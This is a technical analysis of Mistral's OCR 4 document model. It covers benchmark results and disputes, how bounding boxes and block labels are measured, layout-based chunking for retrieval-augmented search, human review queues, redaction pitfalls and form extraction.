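Benchmarks do sometimes give undeserved credit. Doulcet and colleagues describe a page on which OCR 4.1, with annotations turned on, invented a table of percentages. The text measure from their first benchmark gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same as a correct one, while their new measure gave it 58.7. They also applied a version of OmniDocBench's text measure to a page with a sidebar. Moving the sidebar reduced the score to 63.8, which supports Mistral's complaint about reading order. Deleting it reduced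 the score only to 81.9, so omitting text can be penalized less than misplacing it.

The faults affect competitors too. They can explain why OCR 4 scored below 100, but they explain its rank only if they hurt some systems more than others. Mistral calls its benchmark scores "directional" and recommends that users test the model on their own documents.

### Critics and leaderboards

In the launch-day discussion on Hacker News, one commenter complained that earlier Mistral OCR models had done very well on internal tests but then fallen short of "almost everything else on the market", and that Mistral had dismissed the public benchmarks to promote its own. The second complaint is only partly fair, because Mistral published its scores on both public benchmarks and put the OlmOCRBench result among its highlights. But the preference test and Crawl Multilingual are Mistral's own, and outsiders can't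 repeat them from the launch post.

Others objected to bar charts that started at 50 or 95 instead of zero. On an axis that starts at 95, the bar for a score of 98 is three times as tall as the bar for 96. Several also asked why Mistral had not included Anthropic's Claude models.

By the fall of 2026, several small models had scored higher on OmniDocBench v1.6 than the 93.07 Mistral reported for OCR 4. The Xiaomi report lists 96.87 for TeleOCR and 96.83 for its own system, both slightly above OvisOCR3's score. Mistral doesn't say which version of OmniDocBench it used, and the versions differ in their pages and how they match output to the reference, so the exact gap is unknown. On OlmOCRBench, Mistral claimed first place only among the models it had tested itself.

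Mistral OCR 4 did less well on MDPBench, a multilingual benchmark, than on Mistral's internal test. The public part of MDPBench has 2,720 images of digital and photographed pages in 17 language categories. According to *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), the benchmark covers text, reading order, formulas and tables. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* cites the official leaderboard's score of 78.2 for OCR 4.0, with 87.5 on digital pages and 75.2 on photographs. OvisOCR3 scored 88.8 overall. Mistral's 0.98 and the 78.2 on MDPBench don't contradict each other, because the two tests use different pages and measures, but the MDPBench result is more relevant to someone who plans to photograph documents with a phone.

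Rival companies have also tested OCR 4. One of them, Pulse, ran it on 1,820 tables in nine languages on the day OCR 4 was released. *Evaluating Mistral OCR 4 on PulseBench-Tab* (Sid and Ritvik, 2026) reports a score of 86.2% for OCR 4, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 93.5% for Pulse's own model. The score, called T-LAG, measures whether neighboring cells in the original table are still neighbors in the output.

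LlamaIndex's benchmark, ParseBench-2, covers 4,317 pages and six skills. OCR 4.1 scored 67.8 overall with default settings, which put it 17th among 19 configurations of document parsers. The low rank is largely due to charts, since OCR 4.1 averaged 81.2 on the other five skills. LlamaIndex's own LlamaParse came first with 90.1.

Each of the three companies therefore came first in its own comparison. The order of the others also changes, with LlamaParse (Agentic) scoring below OCR 4 on Pulse's tables and above it on LlamaIndex's. The products changed between June and November and the tests use different tables, so these results don't prove bias. Still, a company's choice of pages and scoring rules can favor the kinds of output its product was built to produce.

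For OCR 3, CodeSOTA published a test of 1,355 OmniDocBench pages in December 2025. It reported an overall score of 79.75, with 97.9% text accuracy on academic papers but only 67.0% on newspapers. It would be wrong to conclude that OCR 4 improved by 13 points. CodeSOTA's total matches the average of its text, table and formula results only if the formula part is based on edit distance and not on CDM:

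(90.1 + 70.9 + 78.2) / 3 = 79.7

This is the kind of string comparison that Mistral complains about, and it makes the total hard to compare with other OmniDocBench scores.

### How to measure a box

To test a box, someone has to draw the correct one by hand and compare the two. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

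On the furniture invoice, the correct box for the table runs from (150, 900) to (1550, 1500). Suppose a model returns a box from (150, 850) to (1550, 1400), which starts 50 pixels too high and ends 100 pixels too early:

- Correct box: 1,400 × 600 = 840,000 square pixels
- Model's box: 1,400 × 550 = 770,000
- Overlap: 1,400 × 500 = 700,000
- Union: 840,000 + 770,000 − 700,000 = 910,000

IoU = 700,000 / 910,000 = 0.77

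Many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would pass. But if the table's six rows are the same height, the box cuts off the last one, which contains the total. A user who wants to show clerks the total should also measure how much of the table's text is inside the box.

Once a threshold is set, a tester can count missing and extra boxes. *Recall* is the share of real blocks that the model found, and *precision* is the share of the model's boxes that match a real block. A model that returns only the easiest blocks to detect can have high precision and low recall.

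### How to measure labels

Precision and recall also work for each block type. Suppose a set of pages has 80 real footers, and OCR 4 labels 90 blocks `footer`, of which 72 are footers:

precision = 72 / 90 = 0.80

recall = 72 / 80 = 0.90

Precision matters more than recall for a search program that discards footers, because the program would lose the 18 blocks wrongly labeled as footers, while the eight missed footers would only add some clutter.

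A model can have high overall accuracy across the thirteen types and still fail completely on a rare one. If ten of 1,000 blocks are signatures, and the model labels all ten `image` but gets everything else right, its accuracy is 99% and its recall for signatures is zero. A useful report would give accuracy and recall for each type and list which types the model confuses.

Layout benchmarks such as DocLayNet often score boxes and labels together with one number, *mean average precision*. Calculating it requires ranking the boxes of each type by confidence, and OCR 4.1's type score could be used for this. The tester would also have to match OCR 4's types to the benchmark's categories, but DocLayNet's footnote category, for example, has no counterpart in OCR 4. Checking whether the confidence scores are calibrated would require a separate test.

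### LlamaIndex's test of the boxes

The first test was informal. A day after the release, Liu (2026), of LlamaIndex, wrote that Mistral's model was "competitive" on bounding boxes in the original *ParseBench*, but the post gave no figures. That benchmark was lenient. According to Doulcet and colleagues, a box could pass when it was about 2.2 times as wide and as tall as the correct one, and 50 extra boxes on blank areas did not lower the score. The benchmark checked a block's basic type, but only as one condition for passing.

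ParseBench-2 has a stricter test, on 535 pages. To get any credit, a box must cover at least half of the real block, and the model's text for it must largely match the text on the page. Credit then rises linearly from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at an IoU of 0.9. The invoice table's box, with an IoU of 0.77, would get (0.77 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.67 if it covered 90% of the table's words. Larger blocks count for more, and extra boxes lower the score. A model can split a paragraph into lines or combine two paragraphs without losing points, as long as the boxes fit.

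| System | Score for locating content |
|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | 88.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.2 |
| Azure Document Intelligence (layout) | 83.8 |
| Infinity-Parser2 Pro | 82.4 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 81.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 70.1 |

Twelve of the 19 document-parser configurations scored higher than OCR 4.1, and Microsoft's older service is two points ahead. By this measure, OCR 4.1's boxes are usable but not among the best. Its score of 81.8 could result from every box having an IoU of about 0.83, or from 82% of equally large blocks having perfect boxes and the rest having none, so it isn't the percentage of boxes that were right. The first case would be much better for highlighting a source.

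The score also measures box placement and text recognition together, so a perfect box gets no credit if the model misreads too much of its text. Labels don't affect the score. In one of LlamaIndex's trial cases, every box and word is correct and every label is wrong, and the scoring rules still require full marks. The published ranking has no column for labels.

LlamaIndex chose the IoU limits and the weights for block size, and its researchers write that they have not validated these choices in real applications or against independent annotations. They also ran each system only once. A team using different rules might rank OCR 4.1 a few places higher or lower.

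The same benchmark casts doubt on Liu's early finding that the model recognizes strikethrough well, which matters in contracts because it marks deleted text. In November, OCR 4.1 scored 25.3 on pages chosen for their strikethrough, where an output with no strikethrough marked would score about 14. Both the version and the measure had changed, so it is unclear whether the model got worse. But OCR 4.1 is not reliable enough for a program that needs to know which clauses in an edited contract are no longer valid.

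Annotations improved the chart score but also seem to have increased critical errors, such as wrong amounts. OCR 4.1 averaged 7.13 critical errors per page with annotations, compared with 2.02 without them. Many of the additional errors probably come from charts that the default setting doesn't try to read.

### What users report

User reports can reveal kinds of errors that a benchmark misses, but not how common they are. In the launch-day discussion, one user wrote that OCR 4 read ordinary Malayalam handwriting correctly but mistook a slightly different style for Kannada, another South Indian language with its own script. Another complained that it changed American double quotation marks to single ones. A third was impressed by how it handled the unusual layouts of scanned magazines.

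*Mistral OCR 4.1*, a Hacker News discussion started by spelk, contains more user reports. One user had Claude compare OCR 4.0's text with the scans and found that OCR 4.0 had made up whole sentences in the middle of a page. Another got better results from Mistral than from ChatGPT on handwritten email addresses.

Only one of these reports covers block types in any detail. A user converting a chapter of *Bleak House* into an e-book wrote that Mistral's model labeled the header, titles and references correctly every time. It labeled the line numbers in the right margin as `aside_text` in three cases out of five, though it always kept them apart from the main text. With only five cases, the true rate could be from about 15% to 95%.

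## What changes in search and question answering over documents?

Mistral recommends OCR 4 for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from passages that a search program finds in a collection of documents. Bounding boxes let a RAG system show readers where on the page an answer came from, which was not possible for text with OCR 3. Block types help the system split documents into sensible passages, but this was already partly possible with OCR 3, and studies disagree on how much such splitting improves search.

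### From a file to an answer

A RAG program prepares its documents in advance. Mistral's *Concepts*, an introductory notebook for the company's search software, describes these steps:

1. Extract the text, with OCR if the file is a scan.
2. Cut the text into *chunks*, the passages that the program stores and retrieves as units.
3. Turn each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers.
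4. Store the chunks in an index with their embeddings and details such as the file name and page number.

When someone asks a question, the program turns it into an embedding too and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. It often runs a keyword search as well, because embeddings find paraphrases well but can miss exact terms such as product codes. Mistral combines the two ranked lists with reciprocal rank fusion, in which each list adds 1/(60 + rank) to a chunk's score. A chunk that ranks first by keywords and second by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325, while one that ranks first by meaning but tenth by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307.

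The program then passes the highest-scoring chunks to a language model along with the question. The model receives nothing else from the collection, so a badly placed cut between chunks can keep it from finding an answer that the OCR read correctly.

### One report, cut two ways

Suppose the furniture supplier has a two-page report on its deliveries, and OCR 4 returns these seven blocks:

| Page | Type | Content | Box |
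|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `title` | Late deliveries in 2025 | (200, 180) to (1000, 250) |
| 1 | `text` | The warehouse sent out 4,200 orders in 2025, and 310 of them arrived late. | (200, 320) to (1500, 400) |
| 1 | `text` | Most delays came from one carrier, which the company replaced in September. | (200, 440) to (1500, 520) |
| 1 | `footer` | Internal report. Do not copy. | (200, 2080) to (800, 2120) |
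| 2 | `caption` | Table 1: Late deliveries by quarter | (200, 180) to (900, 220) |
| 2 | `table` | Four quarters with 62, 71, 128 and 49 late deliveries | (200, 250) to (900, 550) |
| 2 | `footer` | Internal report. Do not copy. | (200, 2080) to (800, 2120) |

The simplest way to make chunks is to ignore the blocks and cut the Markdown at a fixed length. Typical chunks have 256 to 512 tokens, according to *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026), but this report has only 360 characters, so the example uses a cut every 120 characters:

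```
CHUNK 1
# Late deliveries in 2025
The warehouse sent out 4,200 orders in 2025, and 310 of them arrived late.
Most delays came

CHUNK 2
from one carrier, which the company replaced in September.
Internal report. Do not copy.
Table 1: Late deliveries by q

CHUNK 3
uarter
| Quarter | Late |
| --- | --- |
| Q1 | 62 |
| Q2 | 71 |
| Q3 | 128 |
| Q4 | 49 |
Internal report. Do not copy.
```

Someone asks how many deliveries were late in the third quarter of 2025. The answer, 128, is in chunk 3, but that chunk contains neither "deliveries" nor "2025". Chunk 1 contains both, so it may rank higher. A language model that receives only chunk 1 could answer 310, the total for the year.

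A programmer could already do better than this with OCR 3. Cutting at the heading marks would keep the short delivery report in one piece, and OCR 3 could return footers and tables separately on request. But the caption would look like any other line of text, and the program could cite a page at best. Some programs, such as an example from the software company deepset written for OCR 2, make each page one chunk. That would separate the report's table from the heading with the year.

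With OCR 4, a program can go through the blocks in reading order and use their types:

- It leaves out each `footer`.
- It remembers each `title` and puts it in front of everything that follows, across page breaks, until the next `title`.
- It makes a chunk from each `text` block.
- It joins a `caption` to its table, going by the word "Table" and the position next to a `table` block.

The result is three chunks, each stored with its page number and boxes:

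| Chunk | Text in the index | Page | Stored boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heading and first paragraph | 1 | First paragraph |
| B | Heading and second paragraph | 1 | Second paragraph |
| C | Heading, caption and whole table | 2 | Caption and table |

Chunk C now contains "2025", "late deliveries", "quarter" and the number itself, so both kinds of search have a better chance of finding it.

### Following an answer back to the page

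When the program passes chunks to the language model, it can label them and ask the model to name the one it used. Suppose the model answers "128" and cites chunk C. The program looks up C in the index, finds page 2 and the two boxes, converts the coordinates for the screen, and draws frames around the caption and table. Because the coordinates come from the index, the model can't make up a position, though it can still cite the wrong chunk.

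Because the frame is on the original scan, readers can also use it to catch OCR errors. If OCR 4 had misread 128 as 123, the answer and the quoted text would both contain 123, but the reader would see 128 inside the frame.

The French company LightOn offers something similar in its search service, which can return bounding boxes with results from PDFs.

A frame surrounds a whole block, so the reader still has to find the row for the third quarter. The first paragraph contains two figures, 4,200 and 310, and an answer that used either one would get the same frame.

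A frame also doesn't show that the answer follows from the source. Suppose someone asks why late deliveries fell at the end of the year, and the model answers that the company had replaced its carrier, citing chunk B. According to that paragraph, most delays came from a carrier that the company replaced in September, and the table shows a drop from 128 to 49. But nothing in the report attributes the drop to the replacement. Orders might have fallen in the fourth quarter. A reader who sees a frame around a relevant paragraph may not notice the missing step. To find out whether frames make readers better or worse at catching such answers, someone would have to test readers with and without them.

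### Split blocks and wrong labels

OCR 4 lists the blocks of each page separately, and its documentation describes no link between parts of a paragraph or table split across pages. If the delivery table continued on a third page, its second part would be a new `table` block, perhaps without column headings. The user's program has to join the parts. After setting aside headers and footers, it could join two tables when one page ends with a table and the next begins with a table that has the same number of columns. For paragraphs, a page that ends mid-sentence is a good sign that the text continues on the next page. The joined chunk needs a page number and a box for each part, so that the program can draw a frame around each.

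Leaving out every footer would also remove any real content that OCR 4 had mislabeled as a footer. It is safer to leave out only footers whose text also appears on other pages, ignoring digits when comparing pages because page numbers change. This would still remove the line "Internal report. Do not copy." but keep a mislabeled contract footnote, because it appears only once.

A wrong `title` label can affect more than one chunk. If OCR 4 mislabels a bold sentence as a title, the program will put that sentence in front of every chunk until the next heading.

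### Does cutting by layout improve search?

Mistral AI writes in its launch post that "clean, classified blocks become better retrieval units", but none of the tests it published with OCR 4 measured retrieval. Research on other tools gives mixed results.

The most encouraging result comes from *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026), in which two researchers at the gas company Nigeria LNG compared four ways of splitting its manuals, table-heavy specifications and piping diagrams into chunks. Chunks that followed the document's structure gave the best retrieval overall. They also took much less computation than semantic chunks, which break where the topic changes. All four methods did poorly on the piping diagrams, where much of the information is in the drawing rather than the text.

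Splitting by structure may also help with financial reports. *Knowledge Compression via Question Generation* (2025) describes a 2024 evaluation on FinanceBench, a set of questions about such reports, in which splitting documents by headings, sections and tables consistently beat splitting them into fixed lengths of 128 to 512 words.

But *Enhancing Document VQA Models via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found the opposite. Its layout detector divided each page into regions with 11 possible labels, and each region became a chunk. Retrieval was less precise than with simple overlapping windows of OCR text. Merging neighboring regions and training the model on the labels helped a little, but the layout chunks never did better than the windows. The paper's explanation is that the regions were too small to give the model enough context to answer.

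Most OCR 4 blocks are only a paragraph long, so they may be too short to use as individual chunks. It would be better to combine paragraphs under the same heading until they reach a reasonable length. The bounding box around a combined chunk would be less precise, but the program can avoid this by numbering the paragraphs inside the chunk and asking the language model to cite one.

Layout-aware chunks can be large. *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (2026) uses the document converter Docling, which produces larger chunks than semantic chunking because it keeps tables and other connected elements together. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from chunk size rather than layout. A fair comparison would give both methods chunks of about the same length.

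Other studies suggest that a simple method is often enough:

- The team behind *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026), an entry in a competition on Ukrainian documents, first used Docling to analyze page layout. It then switched to a much faster tool that converts PDFs to Markdown, and its score did not drop. The team still cut along the document's structure, so the Markdown apparently preserved enough of it.
- *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) tested six ways of reading PDFs with six ways of cutting them. On FinanceBench, the best cutting method was only 0.7 points ahead of the next in mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right page always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. Semantic and recursive methods were 1 to 5 points behind the best. None of the six followed the page layout, so the study shows only that the choice among text-based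 methods mattered little.
- *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that fixed-size chunks were the fastest to make and competitive with more complex methods. One of its datasets was SQuAD, which consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Such text has no page layout to lose.

The best cutting method may also depend on the document. *Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) scored each document's possible chunks on five measures, including "block integrity", and used the scores to choose the method. This improved results on a mix of legal, technical and social science texts.

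Attaching headings to chunks can change search results a lot, though not necessarily for the better. *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) put the document's name and the headings above each chunk in front of its text. Removing them changed the top search result for 86.9% of 1,600 queries. That figure doesn't show which result was better, and the paper warns that relevance labels can be unreliable in this kind of test and recommends judging by human labels or known answers. A program using OCR 4 would have to work out the heading levels from the Markdown before it could build the same chain of headings.

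Because the results are so mixed, the safest way to choose between the two kinds of chunks is to test both on questions whose source pages are known and count how often each returns the right page.

### Mistral's Search Toolkit

Mistral has its own open-source Python framework for building and testing such programs, called Search Toolkit. *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026) announced its public preview on May 28, less than four weeks before OCR 4. The framework prepares documents, searches them, and measures the quality of the results. According to Mistral's *Ingestion*, it can save the extracted text and reuse it on a later run, so a user could compare ways of cutting the text without paying for OCR again.

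The launch post for OCR 4 said it would give the toolkit "citation-ready inputs", but the toolkit's documentation describes a looser connection between the two. Mistral AI lists three features added for OCR 4 in version 0.0.11 of the toolkit: tables within the page text, confidence scores for each chunk, and "basic bounding-box support". Mistral's *Document extractors* mentions the `use_bounding_blocks` setting only in the description of another setting, and has no separate entry explaining what it returns.

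It is also unclear where the boxes would be stored. In Mistral's *Document model*, a chunk has text, a source, and a position such as `page:2:char:0-128`, which means the first 128 characters of a page. It can also have metadata such as the page number, but none of the listed fields is for a box. Users can add their own metadata, so a program could store the boxes there.

The toolkit doesn't split documents by block either. Mistral's overview page, *Search Toolkit*, lists six built-in splitters, which work with characters, tokens, paragraphs, separators or Markdown. It doesn't describe any of them as using OCR 4's block types, so a user who wants to drop footers or join captions to tables has to write that step. The example in the *Concepts* notebook uses chunks of up to 5,048 characters. A 500-word page has only about 3,000 characters, so most pages would fit in a single chunk, and a citation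 would be no more precise than the page.

A program can still find the region of the page that such a chunk came from by matching the blocks to the text, as it would for a doubtful word. It should search the text as the toolkit stored it, because inserting tables shifts positions in the text.

Some PDFs may never reach OCR 4. The toolkit's `SmartPDFExtractor` first tries to read the text already stored in the file, which is free and avoids a call to Mistral's service. It accepts the result if the text averages at least 200 characters per page. Text extracted this way has no bounding boxes, so a collection that mixes scans with ordinary PDFs would have highlights for only some of its documents.

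The average can also hide missing pages. Suppose a 40-page contract has 30 ordinary pages with 2,000 characters each and ten scanned pages with no stored text. The average is 30 × 2,000 / 40 = 1,500 characters per page, far above the limit, so the extractor would accept the document and the ten scanned pages would be missing from the index. Users can recover those pages by forcing the extractor to use OCR.

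## What changes in human review, redaction and form processing?

Mistral AI lists human review, redaction, and form and invoice processing among the uses of OCR 4. Review benefits most, because a program can now show a clerk the doubtful part of a scan next to its text. Redaction benefits less, because a box covers a whole paragraph and one missed name can defeat the purpose. For forms, a second model fills in fields that the user defines, but the documentation describes no link between a field and its box or score, so a program has to reconstruct that link.

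### Building a review queue

With OCR 3, a clerk had the scan on one side and the Markdown on the other, and had to find each passage by eye. Page scores probably arrived before OCR 4, so a program could already pick out doubtful pages, but it couldn't frame the doubtful passage. With OCR 4.1, it can build a queue of blocks:

1. Request blocks together with block scores.
2. Add every block whose lowest content score is below the threshold. Also add blocks that should have a score but don't, such as a table with missing values.
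3. Draw the page from the original file, because the response doesn't include a picture of the whole page. Cut out the block with a margin around it, in case the box is too tight.
4. Show the cutout beside the block's text and save the clerk's correction.

Mistral's notebook of example code has a simpler display. It colors each word of the extracted text red if its confidence score is below 0.60, orange up to 0.80, yellow up to 0.95, and white above that. The letters themselves are colored, so most of the text would be invisible on a white background. The notebook uses the same cutoffs for every document and gives no evidence for them.

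### How many pages should a person check?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs 10,000 invoice pages through OCR 4 and 300 of them contain an error. A clerk who needs one minute per page would take 167 hours to check them all. If the program flags 8% of the pages, including 80% of those with errors, the clerk spends about 13 hours checking 800 pages, 240 of which contain errors. The other 60 pages with errors go unchecked.

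A stricter threshold flags more pages, which takes more time but lets fewer errors through:

| Pages flagged | Hours of checking | Bad pages flagged | Bad pages missed | Minutes per additional bad page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 150 | 150 | 2 |
| 8% | 13 | 240 | 60 | 6 |
| 20% | 33 | 279 | 21 | 31 |
| 40% | 67 | 294 | 6 | 133 |
| 100% | 167 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Going from 8% to 20% means checking another 1,200 pages to find another 39 bad ones, or 31 minutes of checking for each bad page. If the clerk costs $30 an hour and an undetected error costs the company $50 on average, finding an error is worth up to 100 minutes of work. The company should then flag 20% of the pages but not 40%. If an error costs only $5, the limit is 10 minutes, and flagging 8% is enough.

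At Mistral AI's launch price of $4 per 1,000 pages, running OCR on all 10,000 pages costs $40, while 13 hours of checking costs about $400.

Showing the clerk single blocks instead of whole pages can cut review time further. If each flagged page has one doubtful block and the clerk needs 15 seconds to check it, reviewing all 800 blocks takes a little over three hours. But the clerk won't see errors elsewhere on the page. If 40 of the 240 bad pages have their error in another block, 100 bad pages will be missed instead of 60.

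The table also assumes that clerks notice every error on the pages they check. If they notice 80%, they correct 192 of the 240 bad pages, and 108 bad pages remain in total.

### Why unflagged pages need checking too

Checking only the flagged pages won't reveal how many errors the program failed to flag, so the company should also check a random sample of the rest. With 8% flagged, 9,200 pages are unflagged, and checking 460 of them takes nearly eight hours. If 60 of the 9,200 contain errors, the sample should include about three of those.

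Suppose a sample of the unflagged pages contains 12 bad ones. That would suggest about 240 bad pages among all the unflagged ones, so the flags catch half of the bad pages rather than 80%. A new supplier with an unusual typeface could cause this without any change in the review queue.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many pages are bad. If 3 pages in a sample of 460 are bad, the full set of 9,200 could plausibly contain anywhere from about 12 to 175 bad pages. Even if the sample has none, the full set could still contain 60. A company that processes invoices every week can combine its samples for a better estimate, as long as the type of document and the model version stay the same.

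### Do marked words help people find errors?

Studies of speech transcripts and translations give mixed evidence on whether marking doubtful words helps people correct them. These texts differ from scans, but a clerk reviewing OCR output has a similar task, correcting machine-produced text that is mostly right.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, asked 36 people to correct German speech transcripts. Each person worked with no words underlined, with about 4% underlined, and with 13% to 21% underlined. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, so the underlining made no measurable difference. When few words were underlined, people were more likely to edit an underlined error than one that wasn't underlined. When many were, this effect was no longer clear,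 and some participants wrote that they found the underlining irritating or had begun to ignore it.

Inaccurate confidence scores were part of the problem. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine speech recognition systems on English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, 36% to 64% of the errors went unmarked, depending on the system, and about half of the marked words were correct. The participants also had to correct each transcript in one pass as the recording played, whereas a clerk can look at a smudged total for as long as necessary.

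Highlights helped translators with serious errors in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as changed numbers and reversed meanings. Translators who saw highlights edited 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who saw none. Highlights did not make the work consistently faster, and most translators didn't find them useful, even when they were based on other professionals' corrections.

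The same highlights also increased editing in the Italian group, from 5% of the text to between 12% and 16%, but reduced it in the Dutch group, from 14% to between 9% and 11%. There were only three translators for each language and type of highlight, so individual habits may explain part of this. Still, besides drawing attention to errors, a highlight can lead people to change correct text or pay less attention to the rest.

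How confidence is presented to reviewers may also matter. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) reports that varying the playback of recognized speech based on the program's confidence can help users notice mistakes.

In all three studies, people went through the whole text or recording, whereas a review queue decides which pages a person sees. A company can measure how well its queue works by planting errors, as Sarti and colleagues did. If it changes the total in the text of 50 pages and the clerks correct 40, they are catching about 80% of such errors. For important amounts, the program could also hide OCR 4's reading and have the clerk type the number from the cutout, because a clerk who has already seen "1,234.00" may be more inclined to read the digit under the coffee stain as a 3.

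### What a box can and can't black out

Redaction means removing names, addresses or other protected details from a document before passing it on. With OCR 3, a program could detect that a page contained a name but not where it was. OCR 4 narrows the location to a block. The block types help when the whole block must be removed, so a program can, for example, black out every `signature` box. Microsoft lists redaction among the uses of block types.

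A paragraph's bounding box is too large for redacting a single name. In Mistral AI's sample, blacking out the main paragraph's box would cover 5.6 by 1.9 inches of the printed page. To hide only a name, a redaction program needs word positions from another source.

Drawing a black rectangle over a name in a PDF doesn't remove the name. A PDF page consists of drawing instructions. One places the letters of the name, and a later one paints the rectangle over them. The letters are still in the file, so anyone can select the area and copy the name. Scans can have the same problem because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make them searchable.

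One solution is a redaction tool that deletes the underlying text. Another is to convert each page to an image, black out the pixels, and build a new PDF from the images. The new file has no hidden text, but it loses its links and can't be searched until someone runs OCR on it again. The program can also search the new OCR output for names that are still visible.

The OCR output needs to be redacted too. A name can appear in the list of blocks, the word scores, a separate table or a search index, as well as in the Markdown. In Mistral AI's OCR 3 sample, the list of hyperlinks for the first page of the machine-learning paper contains the email addresses of all five authors. A program that removed their names only from the Markdown would leave those addresses in the output.

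### Why missed text is the costly error

A redaction program that misses a name may reveal a witness or a patient, and nobody can undo that once the file is released. Blacking out too much is easier to fix because readers can ask for the missing text.

Suppose a program has a 99% chance of finding each mention of a name, and a case file mentions a witness 40 times. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds them all is 0.99<sup>40</sup> = 0.67, so about a third of such files would still contain the name. To find every mention in 95% of such files, the program would need a 99.87% chance of finding each one.

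Misread words cause some of these misses. If OCR 4 reads "Keller" as "Kellor", a search for the exact name fails. The program can accept words that differ from the name by one letter and send any word with a low confidence score to a person. This won't help when the model skips a line or replaces the name with a different one at high confidence.

Searching the blocks will also miss names in pictures, such as the name on a photographed identity card, because an `image` block has no text. The program should treat pictures as unchecked and show them to a person.

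The reviewer's job therefore differs from the invoice clerk's. The reviewer has to read the text that is still visible to find missed names, because checking only the black bars would just show whether the program hid too much. For sensitive files, that means reading every page.

### What the second model adds to forms and invoices

In Document AI's annotation step, the second model, Mistral Small 4, fills in a *schema*, which is the user's list of fields and the type of value each should hold. For the furniture invoice, the schema might include the supplier's name, the invoice number, the total as a number, and a list of items with their prices.

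Mistral's annotation step saves the programmer from writing rules for each supplier's invoices. One invoice may have "Total", another "Amount due" and a third "Balance", but the model can put all three values in the same field. Mistral's *Annotations* documentation page explains that the user can add a description to each field, which the model treats as an instruction. The description of the total could specify that it includes tax, for example. The user can also add a general prompt for the whole document. At launch, using this step raised the price from $4 to $5 per 1,000 pages.

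Document AI had this feature before OCR 4. According to an older version of Mistral's *Annotations*, the service converted every page of a PDF to an image and sent the images to a vision model, independently of the OCR. The model that filled in the form could then process a tick or a stamp directly from the image. The feature now relies mainly on the OCR text, so if OCR 4 misreads a total, the second model may be unable to detect the error.

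Mistral doesn't give a date for the change, which may have been part of the annotations update it announced in January 2026. The notebook still includes a warning about the eight-page limit that this update removed.

The second step can also fail on its own. Tiwari (2026, February) reported in *mistral doc ai 2505 gives null in the data annotation schema* that the Azure version of OCR 2 sometimes returned no annotation for PDFs with five or six forms, although the Markdown was fine. This is one user's report on an old version, but a program should still treat an empty annotation as a failure, not a blank form.

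### Linking a field back to its block

The filled fields have no documented link to boxes or scores. They come back in `document_annotation`, which is separate from the pages and their blocks. The reseller AI/ML API defines it for OCR 4.0 as a single JSON string, with no fields for coordinates or confidence. Picture descriptions are an exception. When a user requests them, Mistral AI's notebook prints each one with the picture's coordinates, because both are in the same entry.

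Adding fields called "box" and "confidence" to the schema would be a mistake, because the second model doesn't receive the list of blocks or, as far as the documentation shows, the scores. It could only fill those fields with made-up numbers that look right.

It's better to ask for each value twice, once in the form the program needs and once exactly as printed, with the words next to it. For the invoice, these could be `1284.00` and "Total 1,284.00". A program can then look for the printed version:

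1. Request blocks, word scores and the annotation in the same call.
2. Remove table marks and extra spaces from both the quotation and the text of each block, then search for the quotation.
3. If exactly one block matches, store its page and box with the field.
4. Find the number's entries in the word scores and store the lowest score.
5. If there is no match, or more than one, send the field to a clerk.

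In the example, the matching block is the table, so the clerk's screen can frame the area from (150, 900) to (1550, 1500). Including neighboring words in the search matters most for short values. A quantity of "2" might occur a dozen times on the page, and searching for "2" alone would also find it in "Invoice 2047".

The link helps with some errors but not others. Suppose the table also has a subtotal of 1,070.00 before 20% tax, and the coffee stain covers the 8 in the total:

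| What happens | Total in the field | Match in the OCR text | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 1,284.00 | Yes | 0.99 |
| OCR 4 misreads the total and the second model copies it | 1,234.00 | Yes | 0.61 |
| OCR 4 misreads the total and the second model works out the right one | 1,284.00 | No | None |
| The second model picks the subtotal | 1,070.00 | Yes | 0.99 |

The second invoice goes to a clerk because of its low score, and the third because of its missing match. The fourth looks as good as the first, because the word score measures only OCR 4's confidence in the characters. To catch the fourth, the program needs a different check, such as testing whether the subtotal and tax add up to the total, or comparing the total with the purchase order.

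Extracting tables separately could cause problems here because it leaves only placeholders in the Markdown. Mistral doesn't specify whether the second model still receives the tables' contents, so keeping tables in the main text is safer until a test shows that it does.

### Checking for signatures

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts that each need one signature, and 50 are unsigned. Before OCR 4, a clerk would open each file to check. Now a program can list the contracts without a `signature` block. If the model misses 38 of the 950 signatures and reports a signature on five of the unsigned contracts (again, invented figures), the list has 45 + 38 = 83 contracts. A clerk can check those quickly, but the list leaves out the five unsigned contracts on which the model reported a signature.

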